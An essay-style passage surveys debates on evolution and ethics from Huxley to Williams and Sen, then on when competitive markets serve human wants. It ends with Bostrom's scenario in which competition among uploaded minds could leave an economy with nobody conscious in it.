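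Huxley judged competition by the qualities it rewarded, and did not condemn all of it. He estimated that at most 5% of the English population were so poor that they were struggling for existence. Everyone else was competing for the means of enjoyment, and this contest rewarded energy, industry, intelligence and some sympathy. Huxley thought society benefited when people with these qualities gained wealth and influence, though he complained of artificial arrangements that kept "fools and knaves" at the top. He also did not expect ethics to prevail permanently, because he thought that every child is born self-assertive and that changes in the earth will one day bring back the state of nature.

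### Why no ruler could breed people as a gardener breeds plants

To examine an unpleasant possibility that the garden suggests, Huxley imagined a colony of English settlers whose administrator is as superior to them as they are to their cattle. He feeds everyone, keeps the peace and removes the causes of disease, so the population grows until there is no longer enough for all. If he reasoned only as a gardener does, he would then kill the incurably ill, the weak and the surplus infants, and let only carefully matched healthy people have children.

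Some of Huxley's contemporaries thought that a human government could do something like this. He replied that this was like expecting pigeons to be their own Sir John Sebright, a well-known breeder. He was sure governments could be ruthless enough, but he doubted they were intelligent enough. Even the best judge of character, he wrote, could not look at a hundred children under fourteen and pick out the future good citizens. Many of the relevant qualities appear only in adult life, and their value depends on circumstances, since the daring that makes one man a great financier may get another hanged.

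His other objection was that sympathy holds human societies together. He thought people who spent their lives calmly disposing of the weak would lose that sympathy, and then only calculations of self-interest would restrain them. In the half-century after he wrote, the United States, Sweden and other countries together sterilised tens of thousands of people whom officials judged unfit. Nazi Germany sterilised roughly 400,000 and went on to murder disabled patients.

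Huxley set his colony in a country like eighteenth-century Tasmania, and his administrator begins by removing the "native rivals, whether men, beasts, or plants". This treats the native people like weeds in a garden, a problem Huxley did not discuss. In Tasmania itself, British settlers destroyed most of the Aboriginal population within a few decades. Such a colony benefits only the people its administrator wants in it, so opposing natural selection doesn't guarantee human good any more than following it does.

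### Can a product of nature oppose nature?

Huxley held that ethics opposes evolution even though human ethics evolved. He admitted in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic process, as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. But parts of the same system can work against each other. When a man tries to break a piece of string by pulling on both ends, his arms oppose each other, although both draw their strength from the same body. The Forth Bridge is likewise a product of nature, because the engineers who built it are part of nature, yet the wind still strains it.

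The American philosopher John Dewey (1898), in *Evolution and Ethics*, agreed that both gardens and morals need constant work but thought Huxley had misdescribed that work. In Dewey's view, the gardener uses one part of nature to control another. The plants he imports and the sunlight and water he arranges for them are as natural as the weeds. Dewey applied the same reasoning to the word "fit". If fitness depends on conditions, human fitness now depends partly on other people and their habits, demands and ideals.

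Dewey imagined the leader of an early tribe arguing against killing the sick and the old. Caring for them uses up food, the leader says, but it will also teach the tribe foresight and loyalty, and with those qualities it will defeat tribes that lack them. On this view, kindness can be an advantage even in the struggle for existence. Dewey added that inherited impulses are neither good nor bad until people train them, and that courage and patience are forms of self-assertion as much as greed is. He saw the conflict that Huxley had noticed as the effort of adapting old impulses to new conditions. He also found it inconsistent that Huxley thought the struggle for existence had almost ended within civilised societies but still described it as a powerful enemy.

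Dewey was right that "ethics against nature" is misleading, and Huxley more or less concedes the point with his examples of the string and the bridge. But Dewey also said that the fittest with respect to the whole of the conditions are the best, and that the unfit are "practically the anti-social". In a stable slave society, masters and obedient slaves fit their conditions and an abolitionist doesn't. Dewey could answer that fitness includes readiness for coming changes, but then the abolitionist is right only if abolition is coming. Huxley distinguished "fittest" from "best", so he could say that the abolitionist was right whether or not abolition was coming.

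Dewey's point that selection continues in society also needs qualification. In *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1975) stressed that adaptations suit past environments and may do harm when the environment changes. Selection improves the fit only if the same pressures last long enough and act on many competing units. Campbell therefore expected it to work better on neighbourhood laundries than on nations, which are few and keep changing the world they compete in. He thought this neither guaranteed progress nor automatically justified pessimism.

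### Kropotkin on mutual aid

The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin thought Huxley had the facts of nature wrong. In his 1888 essay "The Struggle for Existence in Human Society", Huxley had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show and early human life to a war of each against all. Kropotkin answered it in a series of articles that began in 1890 and became the book *Mutual Aid* (1902).

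As a young man, Peter Kropotkin travelled through Siberia looking for the bitter competition within species that Darwin's followers described. He mostly found animals struggling against snow, frost and floods. *Mutual Aid* describes pelicans that form a half-circle to drive fish toward the shore, and wild horses that close ranks against wolves. It then traces similar cooperation through tribes, villages and the guilds of medieval cities. Kropotkin argued that where the main danger is the weather or a predator, animals that help each other survive better than those that fight each other. Natural selection would then produce sociability, and human ethics would build on that natural tendency instead of opposing nature.

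Kropotkin's examples show that the gladiators' show was a poor description of nature as a whole. The historian Daniel Todes found in *Darwin Without Malthus* (1989) that many Russian naturalists shared Kropotkin's doubts about competition, partly because they worked in a huge and thinly populated country. But the evidence counts less against Huxley's later position, because by 1894 Huxley was writing that the tribes with the best internal order and the most loyal mutual support would outlast the others. Cooperation of this kind may also make a group better at harming outsiders, as when wolves hunt elk together. Kropotkin also often explained helpful behaviour by its benefit to the species. Most later biologists have not accepted this explanation, because a species can benefit from a trait while the individuals that carry it lose out to those that don't.

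### Moore on "more evolved" and "better"

Huxley had warned against taking "fittest" to mean "best". G. E. Moore turned this warning into a general argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903), with Spencer as one of his main examples. Spencer often wrote as if conduct that was more evolved was therefore better. Moore pointed out that to call conduct "more evolved" is to place it in a sequence of changes, not to evaluate it. More evolved conduct might also be better, but Spencer needed to show that it was, and Moore thought he had hardly tried.

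Moore tested any definition of goodness as a natural property by asking whether things with that property are good. Someone who understands the words can sensibly ask whether more evolved conduct is good, whereas it makes little sense to ask whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore argued that "more evolved" and "good" therefore cannot mean the same thing. He called the attempt to define goodness by a natural property the "naturalistic fallacy". He also noticed that Spencer elsewhere judged conduct by whether it brings more pleasure than pain, which makes pleasure the standard and evolution at most a source of evidence about how to get it.

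Philosophers have found the test less conclusive than Moore did. William Frankena objected in 1939 that calling a definition of "good" a fallacy assumes that the definition is wrong, which is the point in dispute. People can also sensibly ask whether two things are the same even when they are, as they once could about water and H₂O. So goodness might turn out to be a natural property. This doesn't help Spencer much, because he would still need a reason to identify goodness with being more evolved.

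### Williams: worse than indifferent

George C. Williams (1988), an evolutionary biologist, supported Huxley but thought the phrase "moral indifference" was too gentle a description of nature. In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, he argued that lightning is indifferent but that the word does not fit a rattlesnake, whose weapons are suited in every detail to killing. He called natural selection "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness" and wrote of the "gross immorality" of nature. He called nature immoral as a pacifist might call war immoral, because it regularly produces morally repugnant results, not because it intends them.

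Part of Williams's case was that biologists had found less flattering explanations for apparently kind behaviour in animals. An animal that helps another is usually helping a relative who carries many of the same genes, or expects something in return, or has been tricked. The rest of his case was a long list of cruelties. In one colony of ground squirrels, other ground squirrels killed about 8% of the young. Among some large mammals with horns or antlers, fights over females kill or cripple 5 to 10% of adult males each breeding season. For comparison, Williams used Houston, which then had the highest murder rate of any major American city. He calculated that someone would have to watch ten of its residents for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one murder.

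Williams's most revealing example came from the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's work on langur monkeys. When a new male takes over a group of females, he often tries to kill their unweaned infants, because a mother who stops nursing becomes fertile sooner and will soon mate with him. The females would all be better off if males never did this. But as long as infanticide gives males more offspring, a mother leaves more descendants if her own sons practise it, so selection does not remove it. Williams thought selection between groups would be no better morally, because a group succeeds when other groups die out. He wrote that preferring it would be like calling systematic genocide morally superior to random murder.

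The journal *Zygon* printed four replies with Williams's essay. In *Response to Williams* (1988), the philosopher Michael Ruse argued that the products of evolution are morally neutral, and that our moral sense, an adaptation that makes us social, is arguably a positive good. In *Befriending an Amoral Nature* (1988), the theologian John Cobb thought it inappropriate to judge nature morally, and wanted people to extend their feeling of kinship to the whole human race instead of treating that feeling as an enemy of justice. Ralph Burhoe, in *On "Huxleys Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective" by George C. Williams* (1988), asked for a fuller view of how nature selects. Hrdy was the least hopeful of the four. In *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature* (1988), she admired the wish to rebel against our selfish inheritance but considered the task "very nearly insurmountable",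 and doubted that anyone could devise a widely acceptable moral system free of that inheritance's influence.

Williams, in his *Reply to Comments* (1988), welcomed Cobb's call for wider sympathy but remarked that favouring kin also leads to the neglect and abuse of stepchildren. He called morality an "accidental capability" that evolution had produced in its "boundless stupidity". He was no more hopeful about culture. He thought better weapons were more likely to prevail than better morals, and that a habit such as smoking could spread faster than it killed people.

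The word "immoral" seems to me the weakest part of Williams's argument, since it invites a dispute about blame that he did not want. The word "selfish" can also mislead. A mother who loves her child may be spreading her genes, but she isn't selfish in the ordinary sense, and on most accounts of human good her love is one of the best things in her life. Langur infanticide is stronger evidence, because it shows that selection can preserve behaviour that harms a large share of a population, without any tendency to correct it.

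### Sen: better creatures or better lives

In *On the Darwinian View of Progress* (London Review of Books, 1992), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen contrasted two ways of judging evolutionary progress. We can judge it by the quality of the species it produces, as Darwin did when he admired "the higher animals", or by the quality of the lives those creatures can lead. Many of Darwin's followers have used fitness to measure the quality of species, but Sen argued that fitness does not establish either kind of quality.

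Fitness is a poor way to rank species because it depends on the surroundings, as with Huxley's lichens. The ranking can also be circular, as when one tennis player beats a second, who beats a third, who beats the first. And survivors have outdone only the rivals that happened to exist. If an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, the rise of mammals owed a good deal to luck.

Fitness is an even poorer measure of how well a creature lives. Male primates that fight over females have larger canine teeth than monogamous ones, but larger teeth are no reason to think they live better. Sen imagined tyrants who keep a human-like species in terrible conditions until it evolves into useful, hardy slaves who breed fast. The slaves are fitter than their ancestors, but few people would call this progress. Selection also does little for anyone past the age of reproduction.

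How people judge progress affects what they try to do. Someone who judges it by the quality of the species may want to breed better people or may prefer to leave nature alone, and both policies neglect the conditions people live in. Sen's example was the thinning of the ozone layer. Natural selection might in time replace us with people who tolerate more radiation, but anyone who values the lives of people now living would rather protect the ozone layer. Protecting it is similar to what Huxley's gardener does when he adapts the conditions to the plants.

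A reader, Adrian Bowyer, objected in a letter that people can analyse evolution but cannot escape it. That is true, but people cannot escape gravity either, and this gives them no reason to value falling. Sen had already considered the related worry that evolution shaped the reasoning we use to judge it. He answered that colour vision may have evolved to find prey, but we can still use it to enjoy Cézanne. We also don't approve of everything that helped our ancestors. For example, we think pain is bad even though it is a useful warning.

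### Why selection need not make creatures happy

Pleasure and pain guide behaviour, so one might expect creatures that do well by evolution's measure to feel well too. The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explained in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) why the good feeling need not last. They treated happiness as an instrument for ranking options, and compared evolution to an employer who designs a bonus scheme. The employer wants output, which here means food or anything else that helps reproduction, while the worker wants only the bonus, which is happiness. Their model makes four main assumptions:

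- People choose whatever they expect to make them happiest, and their output depends on the choice, on circumstances and on luck.
- Happiness has a floor and a ceiling.
- People cannot tell two options apart if the expected difference in happiness is too small.
- Selection has arrived at the scheme that produces the most output.

Without the limits on range and sensitivity, any feeling that rose with output would guide people correctly. With those limits, the scheme has to avoid wasting the range of happiness on unrealistic outcomes. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 100 and people can only notice differences of at least one point. If the scale covers daily food from 0 to 10,000 calories, each point stands for 100 calories, and a hunter cannot feel the difference between two options 60 calories apart. If his realistic options today lie between 2,000 and 3,000 calories and the scale covers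 only those, each point stands for 10 calories, and the better option feels six points better.

When game becomes plentiful and the hunter's options range from 4,000 to 5,000 calories, the scale has to shift to match. An average day now brings him 4,500 calories, 80% more than the 2,500 it used to, but his happiness is still 50. He was happier for a while before the scale adjusted.

Rayo and Becker's own solution is more extreme than this example. In their basic model, happiness jumps from its lowest level to its highest when a person's results reach a benchmark, which reflects what he can be expected to achieve. The benchmark depends partly on his past results, so he gets used to success. It also depends on his neighbours' results, because a good harvest next door shows that the season allowed good harvests, and so he compares himself with them. As the benchmark adjusts to each change, happiness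 keeps returning to its long-run average.

In the model, only differences in happiness guide choice, so a scale running from mild contentment to bliss would work as well as one from agony to relief. Sen similarly observed that carrots and sticks can be equally good incentives. On this account, average happiness need not be miserably low, but selection gives no reason to expect the happier scale.

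In related models by Arthur Robson (2001) and Nick Netzer (2009), happiness rises gradually rather than in a sudden jump, and most steeply over the outcomes people usually have to choose between. The jump therefore depends on particular assumptions, while the adjustment to circumstances is more robust. The assumption that selection found the best scheme is also open to Sen's objection that winners have beaten only the rivals that happened to arise.

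The evidence suggests that people adapt, but not completely. A small 1978 study by Philip Brickman and his colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours. A much larger Swedish study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed lottery players five to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading, although the effect on their day-to-day happiness was much smaller. People who become disabled or lose their jobs also often don't fully regain their earlier satisfaction.

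In a 2008 comment, Becker and Rayo argued that happiness is only one of the things people want, alongside goods such as health, and that people may reasonably choose a richer life that leaves them no happier. If they are right, a process that raised incomes and lengthened lives could give people much more of what they want without making them much happier.

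## Markets as a way of serving human wants, and where that fails

If people can reasonably prefer a richer life to a happier one, as Becker and Rayo argued, then giving people what they want is one way to do them good. Economists have long claimed that competitive markets do this, even though people who run businesses are mostly trying to make money.

### Private gain and public benefit in Mandeville and Smith

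Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician working in London, published a poem called *The Grumbling Hive* in 1705. In it, a rich colony of bees complains about dishonesty until a god makes every bee honest. Lawyers and locksmiths then lose their work, the luxury trades collapse, and the few remaining bees move to a hollow tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, Mandeville was ridiculing the belief that prosperity rests on virtue. He reprinted the poem in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), subtitled "Private Vices, Publick Benefits".

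Mandeville thought that vice benefits the public only with "the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician", as quoted in the New World Encyclopedia's *Bernard Mandeville*. His poem also treats all employment as a benefit, but bees who no longer need locks lose nothing, because the locksmiths could make something that the others enjoy.

Adam Smith's argument that self-interest can serve society does not depend on vice. His famous passage in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) is about where merchants keep their capital. An Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon is uneasy about money he cannot watch, so if profits are about equal, he would rather invest at home. He then invests in whatever will sell for the most. A country's annual revenue is the total value of what it produces, so by raising his own share he raises the total without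 meaning to. Smith wrote that a merchant "frequently" serves society better this way than when he tries to.

The World Economics Association's *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand* repeats the judgement that Smith never said selfishness necessarily serves society. This is true of the famous passage, but slightly earlier in the same chapter Smith wrote that studying his own advantage "naturally, or rather necessarily" leads a person to the use of capital that is best for society. That is a strong claim, but it is about investment, not selfish behaviour in general. Wight (2006), in *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand*, adds that Smith did not endorse free markets unconditionally and thought self-interest needed self-control and suitable institutions. Smith also knew that businessmen dislike competition. One of his examples is a Dutch woollen manufacturer at Abbeville who stipulated that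 nobody could open a similar works within thirty leagues.

Smith did not think that wealth brings much happiness either. In a passage from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that Wight quotes, he called the belief that it does a "deception", though a useful one because it keeps people working. In the same passage he claimed that rich landlords, who cannot eat their whole harvest, end up sharing the necessities of life almost as equally as if everyone owned the same amount of land. Later economists made his argument about production precise, but they found no guarantee that the poor would get such a share.

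### The first welfare theorem

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The first welfare theorem holds that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. In such an equilibrium, each person buys the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford, each firm makes as much profit as it can at the going prices, and supply equals demand for every good. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published modern proofs in 1951. The theorem requires several conditions:

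- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is big enough to change prices.
- A market exists for everything people care about, including goods for delivery at later dates.
- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction.
- People know the prices and qualities of what they trade.
- However much a person has, some slightly different bundle would suit them better.

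To prove the theorem, let xᵢ be the bundle that person i consumes in equilibrium, eᵢ what that person owned at the start, and yⱼ the production plan of firm j, with outputs positive and inputs negative. Let p be the list of prices, so that p·xᵢ is the cost of the bundle xᵢ. Suppose the theorem is false, so the economy could produce another allocation, x′ and y′, which at least one person prefers and nobody likes less.

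1. Anyone who prefers their new bundle could not have afforded it, or they would have bought it. For them, p·x′ᵢ > p·xᵢ.
2. For everyone else, p·x′ᵢ ≥ p·xᵢ. If the new bundle were cheaper, they could have afforded a slightly better one close to it, and would have bought that.
3. Adding everyone up gives Σ p·x′ᵢ > Σ p·xᵢ.
4. Supply equals demand in equilibrium, so Σ p·xᵢ = Σ p·eᵢ + Σ p·yⱼ.
5. Each firm was already making as much profit as it could, so Σ p·yⱼ ≥ Σ p·y′ⱼ. Together with the two previous steps, this gives Σ p·x′ᵢ > Σ p·eᵢ + Σ p·y′ⱼ.
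6. But people can only consume what they started with plus what firms produce, so Σ x′ᵢ = Σ eᵢ + Σ y′ⱼ, and the two sides of step 5 must have the same value. This is a contradiction.

In other words, the supposedly better bundles would cost more than everything the economy could supply.

Step 1 assumes that people care only about their own bundles. If they also care about a neighbour's smoke, they may prefer a new allocation in which their own purchases cost no more than before, and the proof fails. Step 5 fails if a firm can raise its price by selling less. For example, if a medicine costs £10 to make and a monopolist charges £50, a patient who would pay £30 goes without, although a sale at £20 would have benefited both.

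No real economy meets all these conditions, and Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition fails, satisfying another can make things worse. For example, a monopolist that pollutes a river produces less than competing firms would, so breaking it up may make the river dirtier.

### Hayek: prices and scattered knowledge

The theorem describes a market in which everyone has finished adjusting. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that this assumed away the main problem, which is how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper has to know about a particular ship and cargo this week. A planning office working from statistics would miss this, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and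 quality.

Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and a factory that makes cans uses less tin or switches to another metal. This raises the price of the other metal, so its users also economise. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarce.

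Hayek called this a "marvel" but admitted that the adjustments are probably never perfect. His argument only requires prices to move roughly in the right direction, so it is more robust than the theorem. He wrote that people had stumbled on the price system and that nobody had yet designed an alternative that left them as free to choose their occupations and use their own knowledge, though he did not claim it was the best system imaginable. The chronic shortages of Soviet-type economies later fitted his argument well.

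But prices reflect only the costs that producers have to pay. If tin smelting poisons a river and nobody can charge the smelter for the damage, tin will be too cheap. The price mechanism that Hayek admired will then lead tens of thousands of people to use too much tin.

### Alchian: profitable firms without foresight

Hayek's traders understand their own business, but Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked what would happen if they understood nothing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this, although no traveller planned it. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no one changes route.

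Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. Suppose that wages rise and every businessman says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour. Alchian thought that real businesses mostly copy whatever has worked for others, rather than acting at random, and that they sometimes improve on it by accident when they copy it imperfectly.

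Economists often cite this argument to defend models in which firms maximise profit, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) begins with a passage from it. Alchian himself drew the weaker conclusion that a firm needs to make a profit, but not the largest possible one. Like Sen's surviving species, a firm only has to outdo the rivals that happen to exist. Alchian compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the heap.

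A long record of success also proves less than it seems to, because it can come from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The leaders in those pairs would have stayed ahead by luck alone, though some would no doubt credit their own skill.

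Alchian showed how selection can make firms profitable, but not that profitable firms are good for people. Where customers can judge what they buy and firms pay all their costs, firms usually profit by serving customers. But selection favours firms just as strongly when they profit by deceiving customers or dumping waste.

### Hayek on the spread of rules

Hayek later extended this kind of reasoning from firms to whole societies. In 1945 he had remarked that civilisation builds on habits and institutions that proved successful in their own sphere. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that rules about property, contracts and honest dealing spread because the groups that followed them prospered. These groups grew, took in outsiders or displaced rivals, and other groups copied them. The members did not need to understand why the rules worked.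 Hayek concluded that people should be cautious about replacing inherited rules with designed ones, because the old rules may contain knowledge that nobody can put into words.

The political economist Viktor Vanberg pointed out in 1986 that Hayek had not explained why such rules survive within a group. Members who keep their promises may lose out to those who don't, as in the objection to Kropotkin. The rules need further support, such as punishment or loss of reputation.

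Even if group selection works as Hayek described, a rule can spread without being good for the people who live under it. A rule that girls must marry at fifteen and have as many children as possible would help a group outnumber its neighbours, and a rule that rewards men for capturing slaves might too. Hayek accepted this in *The Fatal Conceit*, writing that the traditions that survive are not necessarily good, any more than cockroaches are. He replied that billions of people now depend on the market order for their food, so many of them would die if it were abandoned. That is a strong reason not to abolish markets, but a much weaker reason to keep any particular inherited rule.

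### Wants without money

A market responds to what people can pay for. Imagine one person owns ten loaves and feeds half of them to her dogs, while her neighbour owns nothing and is starving. Giving the neighbour even one loaf would leave the owner with less than she wants, so the arrangement is Pareto-efficient. *Rival views of economic competition* (Ergen and Kohl, 2020) quotes the economist Arthur Okun's complaint that American society lets the winners feed their pets better than the losers can feed their children.

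Real famines can happen in much the same way. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply was only slightly lower than usual. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Some historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, think the harvest was considerably worse than Sen believed. But Sen's general point doesn't depend on Bengal, because people starve when they cannot get food, however much others have. Most people own little apart from their ability to work, so an efficient market would not protect them if their labour lost its value.

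Defenders of markets usually answer that this is an argument for giving poor people money, not for replacing markets. The second welfare theorem supports them by showing that, under somewhat stricter conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. Hayek himself accepted that the state could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing.

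But the theorem requires redistribution that leaves people's incentives unchanged, and real governments mostly tax income and spending, which people can alter. Okun accepted that a more equal society would probably produce somewhat less. We also cannot use the market to decide how much redistribution there should be, because people's bids already depend on how much money they have.

### Costs that fall on others

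Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives a simple example of an externality. Two departments of a company each choose between two projects. Project A earns a department 20 but costs the other department 15, while project B earns 10 and harms nobody. Whatever the other department does, each earns 10 more by choosing A. If both choose A, each ends up with 5 instead of the 10 it would get if both chose B. The same numbers could apply to two firms on a river or, with more players, to fish farmers who all pollute the lake they share.

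Competition can make this worse by removing firms that choose B out of conscience. Nguyen (2026), in *Is competition always the hero?*, gives the example of the fast-fashion company SHEIN. Despite much criticism of its environmental record and treatment of workers, it reportedly made over £2 billion in the UK in 2024, 32% more than the year before. Companies that spend more on avoiding such harm have to charge more, and may never grow large enough to survive.

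The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax such harm. In the example, a tax of 15 on project A would reduce its profit to 5, so both departments would choose B. The tax makes the price reflect the damage, and people can then respond to the price as Hayek described.

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that clear property rights may be enough. Suppose one firm is choosing between the projects and the other is its victim. If the victim has a right to clean water, the first firm would have to pay at least 15 for permission to pollute, and it gains only 10 from doing so. If the first firm has a right to pollute, the victim can offer it, say, 12 not to, and both will be better off. Either way the first firm chooses B, although whichever firm holds the right ends up richer. Coase stressed that this works only when bargaining takes little time and money. Two firms on a river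 can probably reach an agreement, and some villages have managed shared pastures for centuries under their own rules. But millions of people who breathe the same exhaust fumes cannot negotiate with every driver, and people not yet born cannot negotiate at all.

### Rivalry for rank

In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), the economist Robert Frank predicted that economists would one day regard Darwin, not Smith, as the founder of their subject. His main example is the antlers of bull elk. Bulls fight over females, and the one with larger antlers tends to win, so antlers have evolved to span four feet or more. Antlers that wide make it harder to escape from wolves in dense woodland. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win and all would be safer. But a single bull with small antlers would leave few offspring.

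Frank thought that much of human life has the same structure. Two equally able employees, A and B, might be competing for a promotion worth 10 to whoever gets it. Each can work extra hours at a personal cost of 4. If they work equally long, each has an even chance of promotion, worth 5 on average, and otherwise the one who works longer gets it. A's payoff comes first:

| | B works normal hours | B works extra hours |
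|---|---|---|
| A works normal hours | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A works extra hours | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each does better by working extra hours, whatever the other does. So both work extra hours and end up with 1 each, with the same chances of promotion as if both had gone home on time. This can happen without any of the usual market failures, such as monopoly or fraud.

The American economist Thorstein Veblen had made a similar complaint about advertising. He thought most of it only moved customers from one firm to another. In a passage that Ergen and Kohl quote, he wrote that each firm must advertise "chiefly because the others do". James Broughel, writing for Econlib, applies the argument to students who collect activities to get into elite universities.

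The table shows payoffs only for the two rivals. Their combined payoff falls from 10 to 2, but the rivalry does more good than harm if the extra hours are worth more than 8 to customers. The economist William Baumol thought competition in research worked like this. Firms spend heavily on new products for fear of falling behind, and the public gets the products. A reader of Broughel's essay similarly objected that competition between two executives may help a company find the better one.

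Rivals can even benefit each other. *The benefits of competition* (Collins 2012) discusses the economist Ted Bergstrom's reply to Frank. A man whose neighbour improves her garden may work harder on his own, but he may also enjoy looking at hers. A tennis player whose partner improves may take lessons and enjoy the harder games. Collins doubts that these examples are typical, since the man may only be competing with people in other streets. He still thinks that private spending on winner-takes-all contests probably exceeds what is best for society, but that outsiders would struggle to say by how much.

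Frank proposed a consumption tax whose rate rises steeply with spending, which would discourage people from outspending each other without anyone having to decide which purchases are wasteful. In the table, a tax of slightly more than 1 on extra hours would be enough to make both employees go home on time. It would also discourage extra hours that benefit customers, so the case for the tax depends on how much of the rivalry is wasteful.

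### Profiting from mistakes

In the theorem, outcomes are judged by people's own preferences, which economists usually infer from their choices. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that this fails when people choose things that are not good for them by their own standards. They compared the market to supermarket queues, which are all about the same length because shoppers quickly join any shorter one. Businesses likewise take up any chance of profit, including the chance to profit from people's weaknesses. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells 880-calorie cinnamon rolls and places its shops where people in airports and shopping centres will smell them. Nguyen mentions others, such as countdown timers that make a product look scarce.

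Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 why an honest competitor may fail to win these customers back. Suppose a hotel room costs £100 to provide. A hotel advertises it for £80 and charges £40 for extras that cost it almost nothing, which half the guests fail to avoid. It takes £100 per guest on average and breaks even. A rival could advertise the full price of £100 and explain the first hotel's trick. But a guest who understands the trick does best by going to the first hotel, paying £80 and refusing the extras, so the rival pays for the advertisements and gains no customers.

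Defenders of markets reply that reviews, guarantees and the hope of repeat business keep most firms fairly honest. This is more convincing for restaurants than for mortgages, which most people take out only a few times in their lives. These checks also require customers to find out what went wrong. Nguyen describes how Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus model, created the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an old design, and failed to tell airlines and pilots enough about the software that compensated for the engines. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

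### Comparison with real governments

The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that critics often compare real markets with an ideal government. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted them to compare real markets with real governments. A regulator may know little about the industry it regulates, or may depend on that industry for information. The American aviation authority certified the 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Fresh Economic Thinking adds that an inefficient firm eventually loses its customers, while an inefficient government department usually carries on. Voters also have less reason than shoppers to correct their mistakes, because a single vote almost never changes the result. Akerlof and Shiller themselves thought that politicians exploit voters much as firms exploit customers.

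These are good reasons to expect many regulations to fail, but Demsetz's comparison does not always favour markets. Property rights and contracts, which the defenders' remedies rely on, need courts and police. Some interventions have worked well. In 1990 the United States capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let them trade permits. Their emissions fell by more than half over the next twenty years, partly because of later rules, and at a lower cost than most people had predicted.

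Carbon dioxide has been much harder to control because it affects the whole world and no government has authority over all the countries that emit it. A country that taxes its own emissions pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so governments face the same choice as the two departments with their projects.

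## The fear that unchecked competition removes what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worried that competition could go on long enough to replace the competitors, until nobody is left who wants the things people now value. By contrast, two firms that foul a river harm each other, but both still prefer clean water. Bostrom raised the possible loss of these values, without predicting it, to attack what he called the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. That view holds that because evolution has already led from simple cells to conscious people with science and long lives, it will probably go on leading somewhere good.

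Bostrom made two objections to the view that past progress gives us reason to expect more. First, the progress may have been luck, which is easy to miss because only lucky planets have observers. Second, even if it was not luck, the trend may not continue. He spent most of the paper on the second objection, describing two futures in which life keeps growing more complex and intelligent while everything people care about disappears. He saw no strong reason to expect such a future or to rule it out, so he recommended agnosticism.

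### Bostrom's two scenarios

Both scenarios involve uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded people make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic itself. Later it hires modules for language, and even for decisions about its own life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.

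The result may be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom compared its members to corporations. A corporation can be very complex, but most people assume it has no feelings beyond those of its employees, and they would close it without regret once it no longer served anyone. He called a world made up entirely of such things "an uninhabited society". He had no objection to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines were conscious and had a welfare of their own.

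This scenario depends on two assumptions that nobody has established. The first is that minds organised like ours are less efficient than other arrangements. Bostrom conceded that modules might work well only if engineers tailored them to each other, in which case bundles about the size of a human mind could survive. The second is that the more efficient arrangements lack consciousness. If consciousness comes with some ability that every capable agent needs, such as combining many kinds of information to reach a decision, the outsourcers may still be conscious in some unfamiliar form.

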